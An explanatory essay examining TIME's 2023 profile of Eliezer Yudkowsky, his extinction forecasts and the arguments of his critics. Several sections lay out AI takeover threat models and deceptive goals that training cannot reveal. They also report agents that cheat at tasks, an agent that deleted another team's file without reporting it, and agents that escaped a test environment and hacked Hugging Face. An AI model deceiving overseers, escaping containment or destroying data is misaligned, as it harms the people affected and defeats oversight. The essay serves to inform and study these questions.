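# TIME's 2023 TIME100 AI profile of Eliezer Yudkowsky

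## Who Yudkowsky is and what the profile says

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American researcher and writer who argues that an artificial intelligence (AI) much more capable than people would almost certainly kill everyone. On 7 September 2023, TIME (2023) published the TIME100 AI, its first list of the 100 most influential people in the field, with a five-paragraph profile of him. The cover showed 28 of the 100, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Their companies develop the kind of system that Yudkowsky thinks nobody should build.

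Yudkowsky turned 44 four days after the profile appeared. He left school in the eighth grade because of chronic health problems and taught himself. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2009 he started LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning where he has published much of his writing on AI.

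His main subject is alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. He fears a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Programmers produce today's AI models in training runs rather than writing them line by line. A training run is a computation on many specialised chips that adjusts a model until its outputs score well. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe by that method. People in his circle often ask one another for their extinction probability (in slang, "p(doom)"), the chance they give to AI killing all humans.

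### The five paragraphs

The profile in TIME (2023) opens with a badly lit selfie that Altman posted in February 2023, showing him with Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes. The profile presents Altman and Yudkowsky as an odd pair because Altman's company had made GPT-4, then one of the most capable AI systems in existence, while Yudkowsky had spent "more than two decades" warning that such systems could, and likely would, kill all of humanity.

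That span is slightly generous, since Yudkowsky had been giving warnings for about twenty years when the profile appeared. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) traces his career back to a 1996 manifesto, in which he wanted people to reach the singularity, the arrival of superintelligence, as fast as possible. He recanted in about 2003, after concluding that a self-improving AI would probably lead to extinction, not utopia. On its author page, TIME dates his work on alignment from 2001.

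The second paragraph covers his history: no high school or college, a founding role in the field of alignment, the institute, LessWrong and hundreds of articles on the dangers of AI. TIME credits him alone with founding the institute, but MIRI's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* page calls him a "co-founder". The profile also wrongly suggests that he set it up to warn people about AI. The institute at first meant to build a superhuman AI itself, as Ben Garfinkel recounts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. As Garfinkel understands it, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology (machines that assemble matter atom by atom) to wipe people out, and thought the only protection was a well-designed superintelligence, finished in time.

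In the profile's third paragraph, TIME says Yudkowsky "admitted defeat". It reports that on 1 April 2022 he announced a new MIRI mission, "Death With Dignity", and put the chances of human survival at 0%. As evidence that he was not joking, TIME says that MIRI does not match its employees' retirement savings.

The fourth paragraph describes how Yudkowsky gave up on making AI safe and started trying to persuade people not to build it. He began in February 2023 with an appearance on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. "I expected to be a tiny voice shouting into the void," he told TIME, but people listened, so he did more of it.

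In the profile's last paragraph, TIME reports that Yudkowsky went on more podcasts, including one hosted by Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman from Texas, and then gave a TED talk. It reports that he is slightly more optimistic now that worry about AI is going mainstream, but still sees a 99% chance that AI wipes out humanity. It also mentions his TIME op-ed of 29 March 2023, in which he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. The op-ed came up at a White House press briefing, which TIME also mentions in an editor's introduction to its AI coverage.

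The profile's biography of Yudkowsky is accurate apart from the date and the founding. Its account of his pessimism, which is based on the 2022 post, the retirement plan and the 99% figure, is less reliable.

### What he wrote on 1 April 2022

Yudkowsky began his LessWrong post, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", by saying it was obvious that humanity was not going to solve alignment, "or even try very hard". He wrote that MIRI had not solved it but at least knew it hadn't, and that the best work elsewhere would at most give somebody a speculative warning, which managers would find reasons to ignore. Because he thought survival was unattainable, he suggested that people aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

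He then defined dignity as a quantity, humanity's log-odds of survival. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If *p* is the chance of survival, then

log-odds = log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

and each doubling of the odds adds one unit, a bit. At a 1% chance of survival the odds are 1 to 99. At 2% they are 2 to 98, a little more than twice as good, so a project that takes humanity from 1% to 2% earns one bit of dignity (1.01, more exactly). A bit buys much more in the middle of the scale, where it lifts the chance of survival from 50% to 67%. Yudkowsky wrote that he had fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, back when the chance seemed to him to be around 50%.

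Measured in bits, moving from 1% to 2%, or from 0.01% to 0.02%, is as large a step as moving from 50% to 67%. The unit is useful because someone who thinks in plain percentages may see no point in the first two steps and stop working.

The figure of 0% does appear in the post. Yudkowsky wrote that doubling the chances of survival would "only take them from 0% to 0%", and that a project which did so would earn one bit. This makes sense only if 0% stands for some small number that rounds to zero, because the log-odds of a true zero are minus infinity and doubling can't raise them. In a comment under the post, a colleague at MIRI wrote that the post gave Yudkowsky's real views but that the 0% was colloquial. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, both endorsed the comment. TIME therefore reported a colloquial, rounded figure as if it were an estimate.

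"Admitted defeat" is only partly accurate. Yudkowsky conceded that MIRI's research had failed, and he said he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard. But the first question in the post's question-and-answer format is whether dying with dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight. "Don't be ridiculous," he answered. "How would that increase the log odds of Earth's survival?" He told readers to keep working and stay honest about the odds. He also warned them against desperate or unethical schemes, which he expected to fail and cause harm. If the experts turned out to be wrong about something basic, he thought, the people who had kept working in this way would be the ones in a position to take advantage of it.

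Many readers still saw this as surrender. One reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, took the forecast and the goal of raising the log-odds as given and objected only to the mood, which it called depressing and likely to make people less effective.

In the post's sixth and last question, an imaginary reader asks whether all this is an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky replies, "Why, of course!", but then qualifies this by calling it a preview of what he might need to say later if matters got that desperate. The reader is relieved, then confused, and asks how to decide which of the two worlds to live in. Yudkowsky answers that the way to decide is to work out what is true. He meant the joke as a way out for people whom the message would only upset. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) leaves the matter open and calls the post "ostensibly"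 an April Fools' joke. The colleague's comment was more definite, saying that two things in the post were jokes, the reply about April Fools' Day and the title.

That is a problem for TIME, which took the new mission from the title. TIME was right that the despair was sincere, but MIRI had adopted no such strategy, and the colleague wrote that the phrase didn't make sense as one. MIRI's leaders did think the odds were very low, but this was not new, since the Financial Times had reported Soares in 2014 as seeing a 5% chance of adequate safeguards. They had not given up on reducing the risk, and they did not require the staff to share their pessimism. Not all of the staff did. In a survey from about 2021, five MIRI researchers estimated how likely it was that the future would turn out drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what people wanted. They answered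 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The sample is small and the question covers more than extinction, but three of the five were far from certain.

MIRI did change course later, in 2023, but towards policy. *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) announced "a major shift in focus" that made public communication and policy change the top priority. Technical research continued with less emphasis. Harlan explained that MIRI had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about policy. TIME's fourth paragraph gives a good description of the same turn in Yudkowsky's own work.

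### The retirement plan

MIRI does not match what its employees put into a 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, though many employers do. TIME offers this as proof that the post was not a joke, and it sounds like proof because people who expect to die before old age do not save for it.

The spokesperson TIME quotes instead said that MIRI believes AI will disrupt the future so much, "for worse or for better", that ordinary saving for retirement no longer makes sense. Someone who expected AI to make everyone rich could give the same explanation, and Elon Musk did in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that he advised people not to save for retirement in 10 or 20 years because "It won't matter", since he predicted abundance from AI, robots and cheap energy. The missing retirement match does show that MIRI acts on its belief in a coming upheaval, but not whether it expects a good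 or a bad one.

### From 0% to 99%

In the profile, Yudkowsky puts the chance of survival at 0% in 2022 and 1% in 2023. The first figure was rounded, so both could describe the same belief, though readers may take the difference for the slight optimism that TIME mentions.

It is unclear whether the 99% is his own figure. TIME doesn't quote him or mention when he said it, though he may well have given the figure when the magazine interviewed him. Others have attributed different numbers to him. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, lists him at more than 95%, among estimates ranging from under 0.01% for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The best-attested figure comes from Kevin Roose's New York Times article about Yudkowsky, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025). Roose writes that when they first met, Yudkowsky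 put the chance that AI would kill Roose at 99.5%.

Yudkowsky nevertheless objects to the whole practice. In a thread on X, which LessWrong had reprinted by October 2025 as *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he complained that he had spent two decades getting people to stop trading made-up dates for the arrival of AI at parties, only for them to start trading extinction probabilities instead. He listed five reasons against it:

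- The chance of extinction depends on what people do, so a figure means little unless it comes with a course of action.
- Two people with the same figure may have wildly different pictures of how things work.
- Such figures are very rough log-odds, and forcing an intuition into that form may damage the intuition. He said he does not go around making his own mind do it.
- Most people lack the training in calibration (making events to which they give 70% happen about 70% of the time) that would give their figure a meaning.
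- In practice the figure works as a badge, "some sort of weird astrological sign", and the pressure gets in the way of thinking about the facts.

The first two matter most for the profile. One person may think a worldwide halt would save everybody but no government will ever agree to one, while another may think nothing can help. Both will put the chance of extinction at 99%, but only the first has any reason to write an op-ed. Yudkowsky would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

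Some LessWrong readers were unpersuaded. One asked whether he meant a treaty's policy or a single regulator's, and thought his question had the same fault as the number, since both come at the end of a long, hidden chain of reasoning. Another found it odd that a man with such strong opinions about an AI takeover would refuse to state a bottom line. A third told him that the craze for these numbers had grown out of "Death With Dignity". Yudkowsky answered that the post was about changes in log-odds and "at no point tried to give an absolute number". This is fair if the 0% was a figure of speech. But he printed it more than once, and if Roose's account is right, he also gives precise numbers in conversation, so TIME can hardly be blamed for reporting one.

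An estimate of 99% is far above the median among AI researchers. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 answered a question about the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority with high estimates pulled the average up. The survey asked the question in several forms, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the form, saw at least a 10% chance of so bad an outcome.

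On Yudkowsky's own scale the distances look like this:

| Source | Chance of catastrophe | Odds of avoiding it | Log-odds, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher, 2023 survey | 5% | 19 to 1 | +4.2 |
| Yudkowsky, in *The AI Risk Spectrum* | over 95% | under 1 to 19 | below −4.2 |
| Yudkowsky, in TIME | 99% | 1 to 99 | −6.6 |
| Yudkowsky, to Roose | 99.5% | 1 to 199 | −7.6 |

The median researcher's estimate implies odds of survival about 1,900 times better than the estimate TIME gives for Yudkowsky. The gap is probably wider, because the researchers also counted outcomes in which people survive but lose all control. The percentages given for Yudkowsky are close together, but the odds of survival are ten times better with a 95% chance of extinction than with a 99.5% chance.

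The survey cannot settle who is right. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in their own work, had encountered few of the core ideas of AI safety, so Yudkowsky's supporters can reasonably discount the experts' median. People who seek the topic out have the opposite bias. The audience at a public event about it at Harvard put the risk at 50.5% on average before anyone had spoken. The 2023 survey is still the usual point of comparison. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the same question, found a median of 10%, and again compared the answers with those of the 1,321 researchers. The models learned from what people have written about the subject, so their answers are weak evidence about the risk itself.

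### His record as a forecaster

Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, wrote most of his essay after reading "Death With Dignity". He thought Yudkowsky's near-certainty was frightening people who had not examined the arguments, and he wanted them to give Yudkowsky's view no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject. He argued that Yudkowsky had made dramatic, confident claims before that turned out to be wrong.

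In 1999, Yudkowsky, then about 20, guessed that powerful nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and expected it to end in extinction unless superintelligence came first. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) says he claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, but he gave that date for the technology's arrival. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

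Garfinkel also revisited Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement who have a deep insight and, with little computing power, write an AI that can rewrite itself. When pressed on how big the jump might be, he suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in not much more than a week. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and accumulated knowledge. Garfinkel judged that the following decade, in which AI improved with the help of enormous amounts of chips and data, fit Hanson's view better.

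He himself called his examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. Critics in the comments said this selectiveness was the essay's problem. One compared the 1999 forecast to a silly school essay and pointed out that Yudkowsky asks readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. The 2001 forecast included the words "only a guess". The critic added that many researchers still expected a sudden leap in AI ability.

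Garfinkel agreed that he had not defended his main claim about deference well enough and should have explained how he picked the cases. But he did not change his view on nanotechnology. Teenagers often hold foolish opinions, he wrote, but very few conclude that a new technology is about to kill everyone, then found an organisation and spend years working on it. He thought this resembled the present forecast about AI too closely to ignore. That seems right to me as a point about confidence, though a bad forecast about nanotechnology is not evidence of an error in the argument about AI.

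Another critic, who works on alignment, argued that a mixed record comes with entering a field before anyone else, and that people should discount Yudkowsky's confidence but still take his ideas more seriously than almost anyone's. Garfinkel replied that original thinkers don't necessarily give reliable probabilities, and that people deciding what to work on need to know whether the risk is 5% or 99%. The profile gave readers the 99% figure but none of Yudkowsky's reasoning for it.

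## The argument for extinction that the profile leaves out

The only hint of a reason in TIME's profile is a remark that alignment research aims to prevent "Terminator-like scenarios". In the Terminator films, a military computer network treats people as its enemy and tries to exterminate them. Yudkowsky instead expects an AI that has no feelings about people and has other uses for the resources they depend on.

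He set out the argument briefly in his March 2023 op-ed for TIME and more fully in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares. The only question that matters about the book, according to the review in The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, is whether its central claim is correct. That claim rests on five premises:

1. The present race to build AI will end in superintelligence.
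2. Nobody can choose, or check, the goals that training gives an AI.
3. An AI that is indifferent to people would take the resources they need to live.
4. People would lose a conflict with it.
5. The first attempt that matters has to succeed, because a failure leaves nobody to learn from it.

The forecast depends on all five claims. If developers could choose an AI's goals, they could choose harmless ones. If an indifferent AI left people alone, or if people could beat it, they would survive a mistake and could try again. Only the claim about the present race can be dropped without undermining the warning in the book's title, but without that claim nobody has to expect extinction.

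Near-certainty is hard to reach when an argument has five premises. Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only 59% sure of all five. Reaching the 99% that TIME attributes to Yudkowsky takes an average of 99.8% per premise. Yudkowsky has long objected to this kind of arithmetic, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He says people who split a prediction into steps tend to give each step too low a probability and to forget the other routes to the same result. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares much of Yudkowsky's worry, points out in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that there are also many routes to safety. He finds Yudkowsky's assertions "much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument".

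The profile also leaves out a condition in the op-ed. Yudkowsky expects everyone to die if somebody builds a superhuman AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances", but he thinks people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves. That would take careful preparation, new scientific insights and probably a different kind of AI, one that does not consist of "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers". AI research took more than 60 years to reach its 2023 level, and he thinks the work on safety could easily take half as long.

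### From today's models to superintelligence

Yudkowsky gives no date in the op-ed. He says that the important thresholds may not be obvious and that a laboratory could cross one without noticing. His argument also doesn't depend on language models. In his Bankless interview, he doubted that the methods behind ChatGPT would lead to AGI, but thought the money going into the field might produce methods that would. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, puts the chance of doom at only about 5%, yet in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) he is more confident in present methods than Yudkowsky is.

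The best measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its researchers measure a task's length by how long a skilled person needs for it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which they estimate it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold per year. If that rate continued, the horizon would pass a full working year in a little under two years.

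The trend is more reliable than any single figure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for one model, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

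It is less clear how far the trend extends beyond programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can therefore train models by trial and error. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives this as a reason to doubt that the recent acceleration is general. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

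Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are the best-known opponents of this premise. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to find uses for a new technology and slower to trust it with anything dangerous. This is a good argument about hospitals and banks, but it has less force against Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the dangerous system could come out of a laboratory before any customer has used it.

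That scenario depends on whether AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed this directly, and Newsroom America puts the possible speed-up at a factor of two. Outsiders can conclude little from the number because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR was very unsure how to interpret the evidence it saw.

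Even an AI with a time horizon of a year would not be superintelligent by Yudkowsky's definition, which requires it to beat all of human civilisation at every cognitive task. Pope thinks this definition is too demanding, since an AI could be dangerous while still being worse than people at some things. If he is right, the first premise is stronger than the rest of the argument requires.

### Choosing and checking an AI's goals

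Training produces a system that does well on the training examples, but developers can't tell from its billions of numbers what it is trying to do, if anything. In the op-ed, Yudkowsky says that people could in principle make an AI care about them but don't currently know how. The book explains why he expects AI to end up with the wrong goals, largely by comparing training with evolution.

Natural selection shaped people by a single criterion, how well they passed on their genes. But people came to want things that used to go along with this, such as sugar and fat, rather than the spread of their genes itself. Once they were clever enough, they invented ice cream. Yudkowsky concludes that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce a mind that wants another.

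Pope thinks we learn "roughly nothing" from the comparison about how hard alignment is. Training directly adjusts what an AI has learned, whereas evolution changes only the genome, which sets up how a brain learns. A modern person who loves ice cream is therefore a new learner who grew up with ice cream and got pleasure from it, unlike an AI that behaved well in training and went wrong after release. Pope concludes that developers should not reward an AI for bad behaviour. He admits that this is hard, because they often use a learned scoring system without knowing exactly what it rewards.

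Christiano suggests animal breeding as a better comparison. He thinks people bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly across the whole current range of human ability, and that careful breeding might fail only very far beyond it. That would be reassuring about the AI systems of the next few years, but perhaps less so about a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky replied to Pope's post by saying it was long and asking for its strongest point. He was surprised that anyone would argue against a podcast for a lay audience, and suggested picking an item from "A List of Lethalities", his 2022 catalogue of reasons for pessimism. One item is that even hard training on an exact target doesn't give the AI that target as its goal, as human evolution shows. Pope answered that he had already written a separate post against that item.

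Pope agrees with Yudkowsky that training a system towards an objective almost never makes it want that objective. Language models predict text without wanting to, he writes, just as water runs downhill but never digs out a lakebed to get lower. Pope takes this as a sign that the models have no hidden drive, while Yudkowsky concludes that developers have no way to set the drive that a more capable system will have. They disagree about whether very capable systems will pursue goals of their own at all, and comparisons with evolution can't settle that.

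The claim that nobody can *check* the goals is stronger. Christiano agrees that, above some level of ability, an AI with almost any motive would do well in training, because doing well is how it keeps its influence. Developers would then learn little from good test results. But he thinks researchers can study this kind of deception in advance.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book relies on parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. The complaint is largely fair on the subject of goals, but there is now some evidence about how models behave when a task gives them a chance to cheat.

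In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan began publishing such tests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists how often agents running on each of 20 models cheated at ordinary tasks, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%.

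This spread counts against the idea that developers have no say in how their models turn out. Some evidently get much better behaviour than others, though even the best model did not reach zero. But Gray Swan measures conduct, and a model could score 0.8% either because it has no inclination to cheat or because it has learned which kinds of cheating get caught. These tests can't distinguish the two, but a superintelligence would behave very differently depending on which was true of it.

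Other findings fit Yudkowsky's view better. *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Agents Cheat Far Less Than Competitors* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA, recalls that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to the test. It also mentions an Anthropic study from August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, looks for models that cheat without being prompted to, and treats the rates it finds as minimums because its monitor may miss cases. All these systems are far weaker than the one Yudkowsky fears, but the findings are evidence that unwanted behaviour occurs outside his parables.

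### Why indifference would be enough

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence whose goal has nothing to do with people would still kill them, because almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more energy, matter and computers. People need the same energy and matter, and the op-ed says "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". The book adds that people might get in the way, above all by building a second superintelligence with different goals. It also says that an industry which kept growing would give off enough waste heat to make the Earth uninhabitable. The superintelligence would not need to be malicious, or even conscious. Yudkowsky considers any powerful system dangerous if it searches hard for ways to bring about a complicated outcome.

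Pope doubts that the AI would be so alien. On Bankless, Yudkowsky pictured all possible minds as a giant sphere with every human in one tiny corner. Pope replies that the minds people could build in the near future fill only a small part of that sphere. Developers train them mostly on human writing, and he thinks the training method, a lot of prediction and a little reward, resembles how a brain learns. So he expects them to be more like people than Yudkowsky's picture suggests. But a system can predict people well without sharing their values. On Bankless, Yudkowsky made what he called a wild guess that a model trained to predict humans might come to like small human-like things that are easier to predict than real humans.

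Another objection is that even if an AI's goals were alien to ours, the solar system is so large that the AI could take over most of it and still spare Earth. Yudkowsky answered this in a 2024 essay by comparing the AI to Bernard Arnault, whose fortune was then about $170 billion. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of Arnault's fortune is $77. Arnault could easily give a stranger $77, but Yudkowsky argues that this is no reason to expect him to do it.

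This argument works against people who expect to survive because keeping them alive would take few resources. It doesn't work against someone who thinks the AI will have picked up a little real concern for people from training on human writing, because a little might be enough for it to spare them. The third premise, the step from indifference to extinction, is therefore only as strong as the second.

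### Whether people would lose

In the op-ed, Yudkowsky compares the conflict to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a leading chess program, and to the 11th century fighting the 21st. He asks readers to imagine an alien civilisation that thinks at millions of times human speed and starts out confined to computers. He says it would not stay there, because some laboratories make proteins to order from DNA sequences sent by email, and an AI could use this service to build artificial life or nanotechnology.

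Christiano also sees "very little chance" that people would keep meaningful control once incredibly powerful unaligned AI is running on a server farm somewhere. But he writes of AI disempowering people, which would lead to extinction only if the AI's goals also led it to take what people need to live.

Christiano disputes that AI would leap suddenly from weak to unbeatable. He argues that before any AI could defeat everybody with nanotechnology, slightly weaker systems would have either transformed human research or killed people in more boring ways. In his view, an AI could not easily hide its abilities until it was ready, because training weeds out systems that fail to do impressive things. He also thinks Yudkowsky underrates how strongly governments would respond to an attempted takeover.

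Yudkowsky expects AIs to cooperate with one another against whatever checks people set up, so a world with many of them doesn't reassure him. Christiano replies that developers can keep training until they have a system that raises compelling objections to the other systems' plans, so they don't have to rely on the AIs' incentives.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the comparison with chess. They distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world, and want engineers to control AI systems by restricting what they can reach and monitoring what they do. A chess program and a child start with the same pieces, but people start with all the power stations and factories. People do have that advantage, but it shrinks as companies give AI agents more access to get more work out of them. The agents that hacked Hugging Face had already got past the limits of their test environment.

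### Only one try

Engineers normally learn from failure, but Yudkowsky argues that the first serious failure with superintelligence would kill them along with everyone else. In the op-ed, he writes that getting anything right on the first critical try is extraordinarily hard in any science, and that AI developers don't even work to the standards of bridge builders. The book argues that developers can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to kill them, and then have to trust those tests for an AI that is strong enough to do so.

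Christiano agrees that the critical try has to succeed, but he accuses Yudkowsky of moving from that to the much stronger claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment beforehand. Researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures to experiment on, and he expects AI systems to speed up alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous. He also doesn't foresee a drastic jump between the AI that developers test and the AI that could kill them, because developers would keep training the AI as its intelligence gradually rose.

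Pope also argues that a method for shaping an AI's values that works 99% of the time would be close to a full solution. In computer security, a defence that stops 99% of new attacks soon stops almost none, because attackers adapt. Pope sees no such attacker while developers are still shaping an AI's values. Developers could train several models and have them check one another. This assumes that the models fail independently and that none is already working against its makers. Yudkowsky worries most about the case in which one is.

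OpenAI's plan in 2023 was to have a future AI do much of the alignment research. Yudkowsky writes in the op-ed that hearing this should be enough to make any sensible person panic. He doubts that people could tell whether an AI's solution was good or bad. Christiano thinks they could, because in almost every field it is much easier to check an answer than to produce it. In the discussion of *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, one reader sketches a scenario between the two positions, in which AI improves gradually and predictably until it can do research on its own, and then jumps to superintelligence. In that case the early experiments would be useful, but laboratories would still have to stop before the jump.

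Christiano worries that nothing will make companies solve alignment. They can probably build valuable products without doing so, and may not notice they need a solution until it is too late. The op-ed's phrase "under present conditions" matters most here, because those conditions can change if experiments can teach researchers what they need to know and somebody takes the time. Yudkowsky thought this might well take thirty years, and many of the researchers he wrote about kept working because they believed others would go on without them.

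## The call for a halt and the airstrike sentence

Yudkowsky wanted governments to stop all the developers at once, because no researcher or company could end the race by dropping out. Other prominent people in technology asked for less in an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. They called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

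Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. In his TIME op-ed of 29 March 2023, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing and that he respected everyone who had signed, but he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. The letter addressed "human-competitive" AI, while he was worried about what happens once AI is smarter than people. He also thought the work on safety might take thirty years. He wrote that he would have backed the pause if there were a plan for survival that needed only six months, but that no such plan existed.

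### The policy

He asked governments to do the following:

- Stop all new large training runs, worldwide and with no end date, including their own and those of their militaries.
- Shut down the large clusters of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most AI models).
- Set a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and lower it over the years.
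- Make immediate multinational agreements, so that the work does not simply move abroad, and track every GPU sold.
- If a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, fear a shooting war less than the cluster, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

The ceiling has to fall because programmers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation, so AI would keep improving under a fixed limit. If the computation needed for a given result halves every year, the ceiling has to halve every year just to hold AI where it is, and after ten years it would be about a thousandth of its starting level. Enforcement gets harder as the ceiling falls, because inspectors have to look for smaller clusters.

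Yudkowsky did not want governments to present any of this as a contest between nations. If the United States moved first, it would have to show China that it was trying to prevent a disaster, not gain an advantage.

Yudkowsky twice ruled out exceptions to the halt, but in between he said that with "infinite freedom to write laws" he might exempt AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology. Such AI could not be trained on internet text or reach the point of talking or planning. He would drop the idea immediately if it complicated matters even slightly, so the halt he proposed has no exemption.

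Yudkowsky explained the purpose of the exemption to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a day after the op-ed appeared. He did not expect researchers to solve alignment in a few years of waiting. He hoped biology could make people more intelligent, and he thought this had some chance of going right, unlike building an extremely intelligent machine.

The op-ed doesn't hint at this, and some readers wondered what a long halt would achieve. In the LessWrong discussion *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, one commenter argued that engineers learn from failures, so people who are forbidden to build advanced AI will learn almost nothing about making it safe. He also estimated that if only advanced AI can defeat ageing, a thirty-year delay would mean between 1.9 and 3.8 billion avoidable deaths. Another reader replied that safety is partly a problem of government, and that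 regulators could use the time to develop testing rules and spread them around the world. The estimate of deaths depends on a very uncertain assumption, but the objection about learning is serious for anyone who doesn't share Yudkowsky's hope for smarter humans.

### TIME's one-sentence summary

In the last sentence of its profile, TIME reduced the policy to a few ways of restricting "powerful AI". One was a "total halt to development", and another was a set of treaties under which governments could bomb a data centre "in the case of violations".

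"Total halt to development" is too broad. Under the ceiling, companies could still train small models, and programmers could still look for better methods. But closing the large clusters would also remove much of the computing power that runs finished models for users, so the halt would affect more than development. TIME's error is small, because the sentence is about "powerful AI" and Yudkowsky had ended several passages of the op-ed with some version of "shut it all down".

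"In the case of violations" is more misleading, because it suggests that the target would be a member of the treaty caught cheating. Yudkowsky wrote about "a country outside the agreement", which would have no agreement to violate. TIME's wording is partly excusable because he used the word "violated" in the same sentence, as if the moratorium applied to everybody. But in a note of 31 March he agreed with critics that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that a threat to strike the others would be extraordinary. He thought the plan could not work without that threat, because a single country that refused to join could build the AI that kills everyone. *DoomsdAI*, a later newspaper profile in DT Next, repeats the mistake by describing the bombing as a response to breaches of international agreements.

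### The risk of nuclear war

TIME's profile also does not mention nuclear weapons. In the op-ed, Yudkowsky asked governments to say openly that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. He denied it in the note of 31 March, explaining that he meant the allies should destroy the data centre with conventional weapons, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them in return. He still thought the taboo against using nuclear weapons first made sense.

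Yudkowsky's example was a world in which Britain, the United States and China come to believe that a large computing cluster could kill everyone, and Russia starts building one. He argued that the three countries would bomb it even if they knew Russia would retaliate, so they should tell Russia well in advance. He blamed both world wars on countries that had not made clear what they would fight over. He said the warning would be just as important if the three countries were wrong and the cluster was harmless. This is sound as a point about deterrence, but it also means that governments that misjudged the danger could start a nuclear war over a harmless cluster.

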